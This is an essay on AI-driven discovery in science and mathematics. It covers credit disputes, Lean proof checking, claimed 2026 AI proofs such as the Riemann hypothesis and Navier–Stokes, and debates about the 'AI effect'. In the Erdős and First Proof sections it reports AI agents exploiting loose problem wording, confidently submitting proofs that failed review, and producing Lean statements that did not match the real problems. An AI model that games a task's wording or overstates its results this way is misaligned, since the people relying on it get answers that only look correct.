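### The same scrutiny for people

In most of these cases, specialists identified the earlier work only after the announcement. One reason is that the developers' checks were narrow. The A-Lab compared its products with databases of ordered crystals, and a search of publications could not have found Mestre's jumbotrons. Another reason is that the companies gain from large claims. The Economist lists praise, profit and the chance to improve their models among their motives for doing science themselves, and shares in gene-editing companies fell after the ART announcement. But the problem predates these companies, since published papers had already supported some of the robot Adam's hypotheses.

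The disputes last because there is no agreed test or panel to decide whether a hypothesis is new, whereas a chess match has a result. Patent offices apply a rule that separates two of the three senses of novelty. An invention must not have been public before, and it must not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. Insilico's DDR1 molecule might pass the first part more easily than the second. Mestre's private drafts would not count as prior art, because he had not made them public. The rule does not help with the remaining sense, because patent examiners compare an invention with the public record and do not consider what the inventor had read.

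Many human discoveries would do badly under the scrutiny that machines' discoveries now get. In 1897, Ernest Duchesne described how moulds can suppress bacteria, three decades before Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on his cultures. Drug companies routinely make close variants of one another's successful molecules. The crystallographer Richard Marsh spent years showing that published structures had more symmetry than reported, a mistake similar to the one Leeman and colleagues found in the A-Lab's results. Scientists usually forgive this because they also give credit for proving a result, explaining it or making it useful.

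The history of CRISPR is a good guide to how scientists share credit for a discovery. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the odd DNA repeats in 1987, and Francisco Mojica proposed in 2005 that they belonged to an immune system. The Nobel Prize went to Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier for turning the system into a tool in 2012. Virginijus Šikšnys, who had reached a similar result independently and published a little later, did not share it. By that standard, ART is at the stage CRISPR had reached in 1987, regardless of who saw it first.

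Prior knowledge should be checked more strictly for machines than for people. A scientist who claims an independent discovery has read a few thousand papers, and colleagues can usually judge what she knew. A language model may have read nearly everything in its field, including drafts not meant for publication, and only its developer can check. Specialised systems are easier to check because outsiders can search a training set of known crystals or protein structures for near copies. For a general model, the evidence would have to include records of both its training data and what people did, or the result would have to be one that nobody could have written down beforehand. Solutions to unsolved problems in mathematics come closest to meeting that last condition, although they have also led to disputes over credit.

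## Mathematical research as a test

Mathematics is the clearest test available of whether a machine can discover something nobody knew. Its open problems are public, and mathematicians largely agree on what would count as solving one, whereas materials scientists are still arguing over whether the A-Lab made anything new. Software can also check a proof completely, which no laboratory can do for a claim about a drug. Thomas Bloom's website collects the more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

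### How Lean checks a proof

AI developers mostly use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a piece of code, and so is its proof. To state that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes that for any whole numbers m and n there is a whole number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. The proof has to name a k, in this case m + n, and give a chain of permitted steps from 2m + 2n to 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks every step against the basic rules of logic. If the proof names k = m × n instead, no valid chain exists, so the kernel will reject the proof.

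People and AI models usually write Lean proofs with shortcuts that fill in routine steps. Lean's kernel checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the shortcuts or the model. The kernel could contain a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

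The kernel does not check whether the statement is the problem people care about. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Honest mistakes are also easy to make. Lean's basic whole numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 gives 0, and a careless translation of a problem involving subtraction may be much easier than the original. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, reduces this work because experts have already examined its definitions.

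### Specialised provers and general-purpose models

Google DeepMind's first successful provers were specialised. AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, paired a language model trained on 100 million artificial geometry exercises with a program that deduced facts about a diagram. When the program got stuck, the model added a point or line to the diagram and the program tried again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

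In July 2024, AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean, treating what remained to prove as the position in a game and proof steps as the moves. A network suggested steps and estimated how close the proof was to completion, and Lean's kernel checked whether it was finished. AlphaProof was trained on about a million problems that a Gemini model had translated into Lean. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours.

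At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, in ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through many steps before answering. todayheadline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* objects that such models often generate several solutions and submit the best, and quotes the Olympiad's president as saying that he could not validate the methods or rule out human help. These are good reasons not to compare the models with students. Comparing them with AlphaProof is more useful, because they overtook a system built for formal proof without being built for it themselves. But Harmonic, a start-up that makes a Lean prover, also reported solving five problems that year, so specialised provers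 were still competitive.

### Erdős problems and other early results

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, whose site lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

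Tony Feng and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, reported a more systematic test in early 2026. They gave 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open to an agent based on Gemini. The agent checked its own answers and kept 212 candidates. Experts graded 200 of these and judged 137 fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question that Erdős evidently meant. The remaining 50 exploited loose wording or misread the problem. By the team's first count, eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five apparently new solutions. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

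Lean would have caught the 137 wrong answers but not the 50, which were valid answers to the wrong questions. Experts' time was also the scarce resource, and they had to read about 15 answers for each useful one.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten problems from their own unpublished research. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI thought an internal model, working with human experts, had probably solved six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those.

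Progress was much faster from May. That month OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when one polynomial transformation can undo another. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that in August he published a hundred-page proof about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere.

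Another result in August concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly prime numbers thin out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the formula misses by about 1,700. If the hypothesis is true, the error there cannot exceed about 26,000, and in general it grows only a little faster than the square root of x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function, which for large enough s is

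ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The function can be extended to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann thought all its other zeros probably have a real part of ½, which would put them on a line called the critical line.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but did prove that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42%. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and it was later formalized in Lean. A later proof by a different method gave the same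 figure.

Of the year's results, this came closest to an autonomous mathematical discovery. The paper names Claude as its author, but states that the employee, Jarred Sumner, "guided the investigation", and that two mathematicians take responsibility for communicating the result. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* includes an account of the runs, which Claude wrote from its own logs, and warns that nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it.

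### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The Millennium problem is whether the motion of an idealised fluid that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time, called blowup. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force. The proof left open the case without a force, which many mathematicians care more about. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the evaluation.

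About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and converting it to Lean took another 17. The run produced about 130 billion tokens. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents had some help from people. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares his team to a bumblebee that carried ideas between groups of agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians directed the agents.

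The dispute over credit began at once. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent about a year on related problems, with help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published blowup results, with Lean proofs, for several related fluid equations with smooth forces. They had extended a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that the method adds small, fast ripples to a flow one after another. The slower motion amplifies each new ripple until that ripple dominates the flow, and then the next one is added.

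Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of the pair's progress, and he questioned whether the company had drawn on drafts they kept in Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that it turned to the problem after hearing that others were working on similar research. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. Outsiders cannot check either account. But even by OpenAI's account, the company learned that mathematicians were making progress, which is valuable to know when deciding where to spend millions of dollars on computing. People therefore contributed to the choice of problem.

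According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean code does not correspond to OpenAI's 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the claim that blowup happens, but it does not certify the argument in the paper.

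### Hundreds of manuscripts and three large claims

In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which concern 372 open problems according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn or corrected some of them because of errors that affected the results. The mathematician Melissa Lee reported that a senior colleague had tried to read one on a problem he had long found interesting, and would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. CzechCrunch also reports that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs did not match the real problem or relied on non-standard assumptions. Mathematicians will need to read far more of the manuscripts before anyone can fairly estimate the error rate.

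On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Earlier proofs covered only spaces of up to three dimensions. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof would not by itself make 3-SAT or other NP-complete problems easy, since a method can be faster than exponential and still too slow to be practical. OpenAI released the model's output on both results so that specialists could start working out what it means.

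The remaining claim concerned another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically sound. Solving the problem requires a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint reports that the committee released the code, about a million lines, but not the written proof, which its members said they did not claim to understand fully.

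Peter Woit, the Columbia mathematician who called the quantum-gravity preprint worthless, disputes that this is half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description, which excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory. A weak-existence proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but establishes little about the limit's properties. If he is right, the proof may be correct and important without meeting the terms of the problem. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the result a very important milestone. He noted that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and thought ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and expects proving it to take much longer.

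### The Riemann hypothesis and unforced Navier–Stokes

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. A month earlier, Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

The note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how the two divided the work. The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial that, along with several of its derivatives, equals zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial can have only a limited number of such zeros, which limited the number of points. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to adapt his method to them.

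Alpöge says he had them combine two very different ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was new, and steered the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. This led them to chain together many theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, as a substitute for derivatives. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and Hindustan Times reports his warning that his summary of some parts might make no sense. His timeline of the work starts with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the output of another company's model may also have helped.

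The checking was unusually thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement already in Mathlib, which is that every zero of the function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. The statement excludes s = 1, where the function has no value but Lean must assign one. Several kernels accepted the proof, and two of them come with proofs of their own reliability. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the code uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions.

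The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted the solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The institute's president said that the rules date from before AI.

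On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the strategy as one that specialists expected might work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution lies close to it. Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper has a Lean version, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, without which nobody outside the team can fully check the result. Their human-readable proof for the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, is further along.

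### General ability or cheap checking

General-purpose models, not successors to AlphaProof, produced the year's most famous results. This fits the bet by Mark Chen of OpenAI that one broad model will be best at everything. The Riemann proof also seems to need breadth, at least within mathematics. Tao says that, on a first look, it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Few people know all of this mathematics, and Alpöge says he is not well versed in some of it.

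However, the companies have put far more money into general models than anyone has put into specialised provers. The general models have also had a lot of specialised training. According to The New York Times, developers have them work through thousands of mathematical problems and reinforce the methods that lead to right answers. This works much better for mathematics than for philosophy or creative writing, where nobody can define a right answer precisely. A fair comparison would need a model of the same size trained only on mathematics.

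The start-up Axiom Math is testing something similar by training its own models to be good at mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean. But these results were already known, so the translation is weak evidence about whether a specialised model could find new ones.

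The other reading, that mathematics resembles chess, is largely right but does not explain everything. People chose every famous problem on the list, stated it exactly and knew how to recognise a solution, and nobody had to run experiments or wait for observations. But according to OpenAI, the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before converting it to Lean, so for most of the search they apparently had no definitive check on the whole argument. They had to judge which half-finished ideas were promising, as a mathematician does. Easy checking probably mattered more in training, when the agents used it to learn that judgement. A chess player also has all the pieces at the start, whereas a hard proof depends on intermediate statements that the problem does not mention, just as the Riemann hypothesis does not mention chaining theta lifts.

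Gusev and Bernal Neira tried a similar approach outside pure mathematics. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and access to papers and tools, but no scientific ideas. In a few weeks the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimated that a full review would take months, and they do not claim that all the work is correct or new. If the rest is also sound, agents can do research beyond famous problems with exact statements. That research would still be limited to theory, since the agents proposed laboratory experiments but did not run them.

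Of the three versions of the original claim, the mathematical results favour the prediction, because broad systems got there first, but they do not establish necessity. A defender of the necessity claim can say that models able to do this must be generally intelligent, but that needs separate evidence. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, they would be a serious counterexample to the necessity claim, provided that they could also solve those problems without human steering. Nobody has shown that for the Riemann proof, which Alpöge steered. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many people in mathematics see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines together make discoveries that neither could make alone.

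### Solving problems and building theories

Timothy Gowers wrote in 2000 that mathematics has two cultures, one that solves problems and one that builds theories. The two often overlap. In 1949 André Weil proposed a set of conjectures that included a broader version of the problem Stepanov later simplified. Alexander Grothendieck and others rebuilt much of geometry to try to prove them, and Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974. Mathematicians have used Grothendieck's theory ever since for purposes unrelated to Weil's conjectures.

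Many hoped that the Riemann hypothesis would have the same effect. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may contain such a connection, since Alpöge calls one of its starting ideas "new and shocking". But he also expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and nobody has yet extracted a theory from it that mathematicians can apply elsewhere. According to Witten, the Yang–Mills result finishes a programme that a person had already laid out. The 2026 results are therefore very strong evidence that machines can solve stated problems, but they leave open whether machines can build theories.

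For most of history, mathematicians could be sure of a proof only by following it, so checking a result meant understanding it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken separated the two in 1976, when they used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. But they had devised the plan themselves and left only the cases to the machine. With the Riemann proof, even its human author says he does not understand parts of the plan.

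Mathematicians disagree about how bad this is. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that one does not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book. James Maynard of Oxford was excited that someone had solved the problem but disappointed that nobody yet knows why the result is true. He had complained similarly about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Tao compares using AI this way to having a machine lift weights for you. In September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

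The gap may close quickly with AI's help. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions within five days, one of about 300,000 lines, written for readability, and one of about 76,000. So most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an explanation using Claude, Codex and Gemini. His second draft is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several steps.

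King's rules for the Nobel Turing Challenge require a system to explain its result and the result's limits, and the Riemann proof does not yet meet that standard. Deutsch would go further, since he thinks the important kind of new knowledge consists of explanations. But a theorem is useful before anyone understands it. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them are now proved. An unexplained answer in medicine or materials science is much harder to use, because no software can certify it and researchers would have to test it case by case.

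## Calling a success a tool or a search after the fact

AI researchers have heard complaints like those about the 2026 proofs before. They call it the AI effect when people stop treating a task as a mark of intelligence once a machine can do it. Daring Fireball (2016) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that every time somebody made a computer do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said, "That's not thinking."

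The best-known statement of the effect, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, is a misquotation usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler writes that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970. He was talking about how people see themselves, not which projects get the label "AI". He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

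The AI effect is awkward for anyone who thinks discovery requires general intelligence. If a machine made a Nobel-level discovery alone and a critic said it wasn't thinking, the critic would have conceded that such discoveries don't require thinking, and the necessity claim would be false. To save the claim, its defender must say either that people did the decisive part or that the machine is generally intelligent. Either answer may be correct, but a defender who can choose whichever one suits the case never has to accept a counterexample.

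### Giving the credit to people

Scientists began redescribing AlphaFold almost as soon as it succeeded. Soon after the December 2020 announcement, the Chemistry World column *Predicting protein structure doesn't necessarily say much about function* argued that the program evaded the protein-folding problem instead of solving it, because it found correlations between sequences and known shapes but did not explain how a protein folds. In Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, Derek Lowe similarly described the program as good at recognising known folding patterns and assembling them.

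After the Nobel Prize in October 2024, the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in *The Nobel Prizes for Chemistry and for Physics* (2024), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that AI had not decided to tackle the problem and was only a tool. Demis Hassabis, who shared the prize, agreed in a telephone interview, Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), calling such systems tools that cannot work out the right question, hypothesis or conjecture. He also told a press conference that human ingenuity "comes in first" and that AI "just sort of analyses data right now", according to Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024). Hassabis had little reason to belittle AlphaFold, though this account also gave him some of the credit.

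Critics described AlphaEvolve as a search, as they had its predecessor, FunSearch. Davis (2024) described FunSearch in the title of a review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, as a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by repeatedly varying and selecting them. Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn't a milestone in scientific discovery*, objected that people had to write new code for each problem and that the language model had only a narrow role. After AlphaEvolve appeared in May 2025, Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called it "no more an agent than a desk calculator" and pointed out that distinguished mathematicians had suggested its problems.

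OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 drew a similar reaction. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University told AFP, in an article carried as The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), that he was awed by the feat but that the agents were following an approach other mathematicians had developed over many years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI was still not making the "leaps of creativity" that produce new mathematics. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) denied that AI had really solved the problem, because OpenAI had supplied an answer but a solution also needs a proof that mathematicians can understand and use.

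### Calling the system general

The opposite response is to count the success as evidence that the system is general. Nature's headline on AlphaEvolve called it a "general-purpose science AI". In the same article, which Scientific American reprinted as *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the physicist Mario Krenn called AlphaEvolve the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose language models. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, said AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can turn into code. Davis thought "general-purpose" was the exact opposite of the truth, and gave his prize for hype to an article that called AlphaEvolve a groundbreaking step toward artificial general intelligence.

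Krenn and Frieder can both be right. AlphaEvolve uses a general-purpose model, but the system works only if a computer can score the answers. The discovery itself doesn't support the further step from "general-purpose" to "generally intelligent."

A defender of the necessity claim who says that a model must be generally intelligent because it made a discovery is assuming the claim, so the discovery can neither confirm the claim nor count against it. The inference is tempting because many people already regard discovery as a sign of intelligence. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, draws a more limited and reasonable conclusion. It says that a truly original and important prediction, later confirmed in a laboratory, would make it hard to deny that a model had at least some form of intelligence.

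Hofstadter had predicted that a chess program able to beat anyone would be generally intelligent, but nobody could seriously say that of Deep Blue, so the prediction had to be dropped. It is equally hard to call AlphaFold generally intelligent. Language models, by contrast, can already do many other things, so an observer who calls one general can point to those abilities and may be right. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the leading models generally intelligent in 2023, well before the 2026 proofs, so nobody can accuse them of changing the label to rescue a claim about discovery.

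Some people give machines more credit without calling them generally intelligent. Datta (2024), in *Nobel for protein folding sparks debate on AI's role in scientific prizes*, recalls a July 2022 column which said that AI had already done at least two pieces of research that deserved Nobel Prizes, including working out how to control the magnetic fields in a fusion reactor. The Conversation's *AI was central to two of 2024's Nobel prize categories* (2024) suggests that an AI tool might one day win the main prize while people need a category of their own. If a specialised fusion controller had earned a Nobel Prize by its own work, the claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence would already be false. But people chose the reactor, the goal and the measure of success, so Datta's example overstates the machine's part, though the objection "that's not thinking" can understate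 it.

### When redescription is fair

Calling a system a tool is fair if people did the work that the claim is about. It can also be fair to revise one's opinion of a task. Anyone who once thought chess needed general intelligence and now thinks it needs only search has learned something from Deep Blue. It is unfair to lower the value of a result only because a machine produced it. Three questions help to separate these cases:

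- Did anyone state the objection, or the standard behind it, before the result?
- Does the critic name a step that the machine did not do?
- Would the same objection disqualify work for which people get credit?

The complaint that AlphaFold evaded the folding problem rests on an old standard. Chemistry World traces the search for the rules of folding to Christian Anfinsen's work in the 1950s, and AlphaFold did not find those rules or the path a protein takes as it folds. McDonough (2024), in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*, describes how John Kendrew and Max Perutz set out in the early 1950s to build a three-dimensional model of a protein. They succeeded and shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though they also did not explain how proteins fold. The complaint is therefore a good reason to say that folding remains unexplained, but not to deny that AlphaFold's result was important.

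Hassabis's objection that people supplied the question and hypothesis matters more for the necessity claim, and it passes on all three counts. Csikszentmihalyi made much the same objection to BACON in 1988, the missing steps are clear, and a human who only computed answers to someone else's exactly specified problem would not get the main credit either. Ball, in *Who won the Nobel prizes of 2024*, reports a weaker complaint, that AlphaFold does not think like a chemist and just throws computing power at the problem. Without a statement of what a chemist would have done that the program did not, that complaint is only a preference for one method over another.

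The description of AlphaEvolve as search passes the first question, because Davis had applied it to FunSearch sixteen months earlier, but it fails the others. Simon thought all discovery was search, so calling AlphaEvolve a search doesn't identify anything it lacks. People also get credit for results they find by computer search. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions it found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Davis finds two recent papers by people more interesting than this arrangement. One studied geometric symmetries and the other improved bounds by numerical optimisation, but the second also relied on a computer to do the searching.

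A narrower objection, that the user supplies large parts of the discovery, is valid. The user gives AlphaEvolve a question, criteria for judging answers and a first solution to improve. In *Math breakthroughs, AI systems & the value of feedback*, Duraisamy (2025) rejects both the description "just searching" and the claim that AI did mathematics people couldn't do. He describes a system that proposes ideas and depends on reliable tools and scores to select among them, which seems about right.

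De Toffoli and Duede's objection to the Navier–Stokes proof mostly passes. They cite a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston on understanding as the aim of proof, and the Clay Institute's statement that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". They name the missing step, an intelligible proof, and expect that future AI systems could supply one. They also hold people to the same standard, noting that a brilliant argument with gaps is not a complete solution either. But mathematicians credit Appel and Haken with proving the four-colour theorem, although nobody checks all its cases by hand. It is therefore fairer to call the Navier–Stokes result "not yet a useful solution" than "not really solved". The objection does little to support the necessity claim, because a machine that finds a correct proof has still found it even if nobody understands it.

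Antieau's remark is weaker as an argument for denying the machine credit. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun, and the Clay Institute still awarded him its prize, which he declined. The remark is fair, though, as a statement about who deserves a share of the credit. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) reports that Buckmaster applied the same standard to himself, saying that neither he and Alpöge nor any language model had invented the approach, and crediting Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

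Most mathematicians would fail Abouzaid's demand for creative leaps if it were a test of intelligence. McCorduck made this point in an essay for the website Edge, conceding that machines don't think like Einstein, "but then neither do most people". The demand is a reasonable standard for great discoveries, and Abouzaid stated it two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now ask whether the idea that Alpöge calls new and shocking is such a leap, and how much of it came from Claude.

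### Rules that a machine could never satisfy

An objection can be stated in advance and still be impossible to answer with evidence. A critic in The American Scholar acknowledges that computers keep performing feats that seem to show thinking, while critics like him keep insisting that they do not think. He relies on Ada Lovelace's remark, from the 1840s, that a computer can do whatever people know how to order it to do. Nobody can accuse him of changing his standard after the fact, but he would respond the same way to any discovery.

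Georgescu comes close to this when she discusses understanding. She accepts that machines make discoveries, but she follows the philosopher Henk de Regt in holding that a theory is intelligible only to scientists with the skill to use it, and concludes that understanding depends on human participation. A reader of her essay asked what human scientists have that another layer of AI, built to apply the discoveries, would lack. She would need to answer that question to show that the participants must be human.

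King's rule about the research loop is more useful because a machine could satisfy it. He says an AI scientist must complete the whole research cycle, from choosing a question to revising its beliefs after the experiment, and that "Any break in that loop returns the system to the status of a tool." He published this in August 2026, before the autumn's announcements, and a critic can apply it by looking for a missing step. By this rule AlphaFold is a tool because it neither chooses questions nor tests its predictions, and AlphaEvolve is one because people choose the question and the measure of success.

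However, the rule would demote many great scientists if it were applied strictly to people. Einstein explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit using astronomers' observations, so his loop had a break at the observation step. The rule also fits poorly with King's scale, which gives some autonomy to systems with breaks in the loop. The rule works better if it counts only the breaks where people made the decisions, as when the chemists working with Gemini and Maria found out why most of the reactions had failed.

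### Whether criteria fixed in advance would settle it

RAND's commentary predicted in June 2025 that people would argue for years over whether language models can make discoveries. Its reasons were that "useful" and "novel" are vague, that researchers' judgements of importance depend partly on taste and fashion, and that when a scientist works through ideas with a model, it is hard to tell afterwards how much credit the model deserves. It also predicted that some experts would call a result groundbreaking while others called it obvious, as biologists did over Anthropic's enzyme system fifteen months later. It suggested that the easiest successes would come in pure mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

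The commentary underestimated how decisive those successes would be. It doubted that an AI would soon indisputably demonstrate good and useful new ideas, but the Lean community certified the Riemann proof seventeen months later, and nobody disputes that the problem mattered. People still argued over credit and understanding, much as RAND expected.

RAND also proposed its own standard. It noted that some might call systems such as AlphaFold "souped-up supercomputers", and asked instead for a new conceptual idea, such as Darwin's natural selection, that makes people say "I get it now" once someone explains it, and that they can then build on. The Riemann proof hasn't yet met this standard. Saying so is not an instance of the AI effect, because RAND published the standard before the proof existed. Applying the standard still requires judgement, because experts will differ over how much new insight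 a simplified version of the proof contains.

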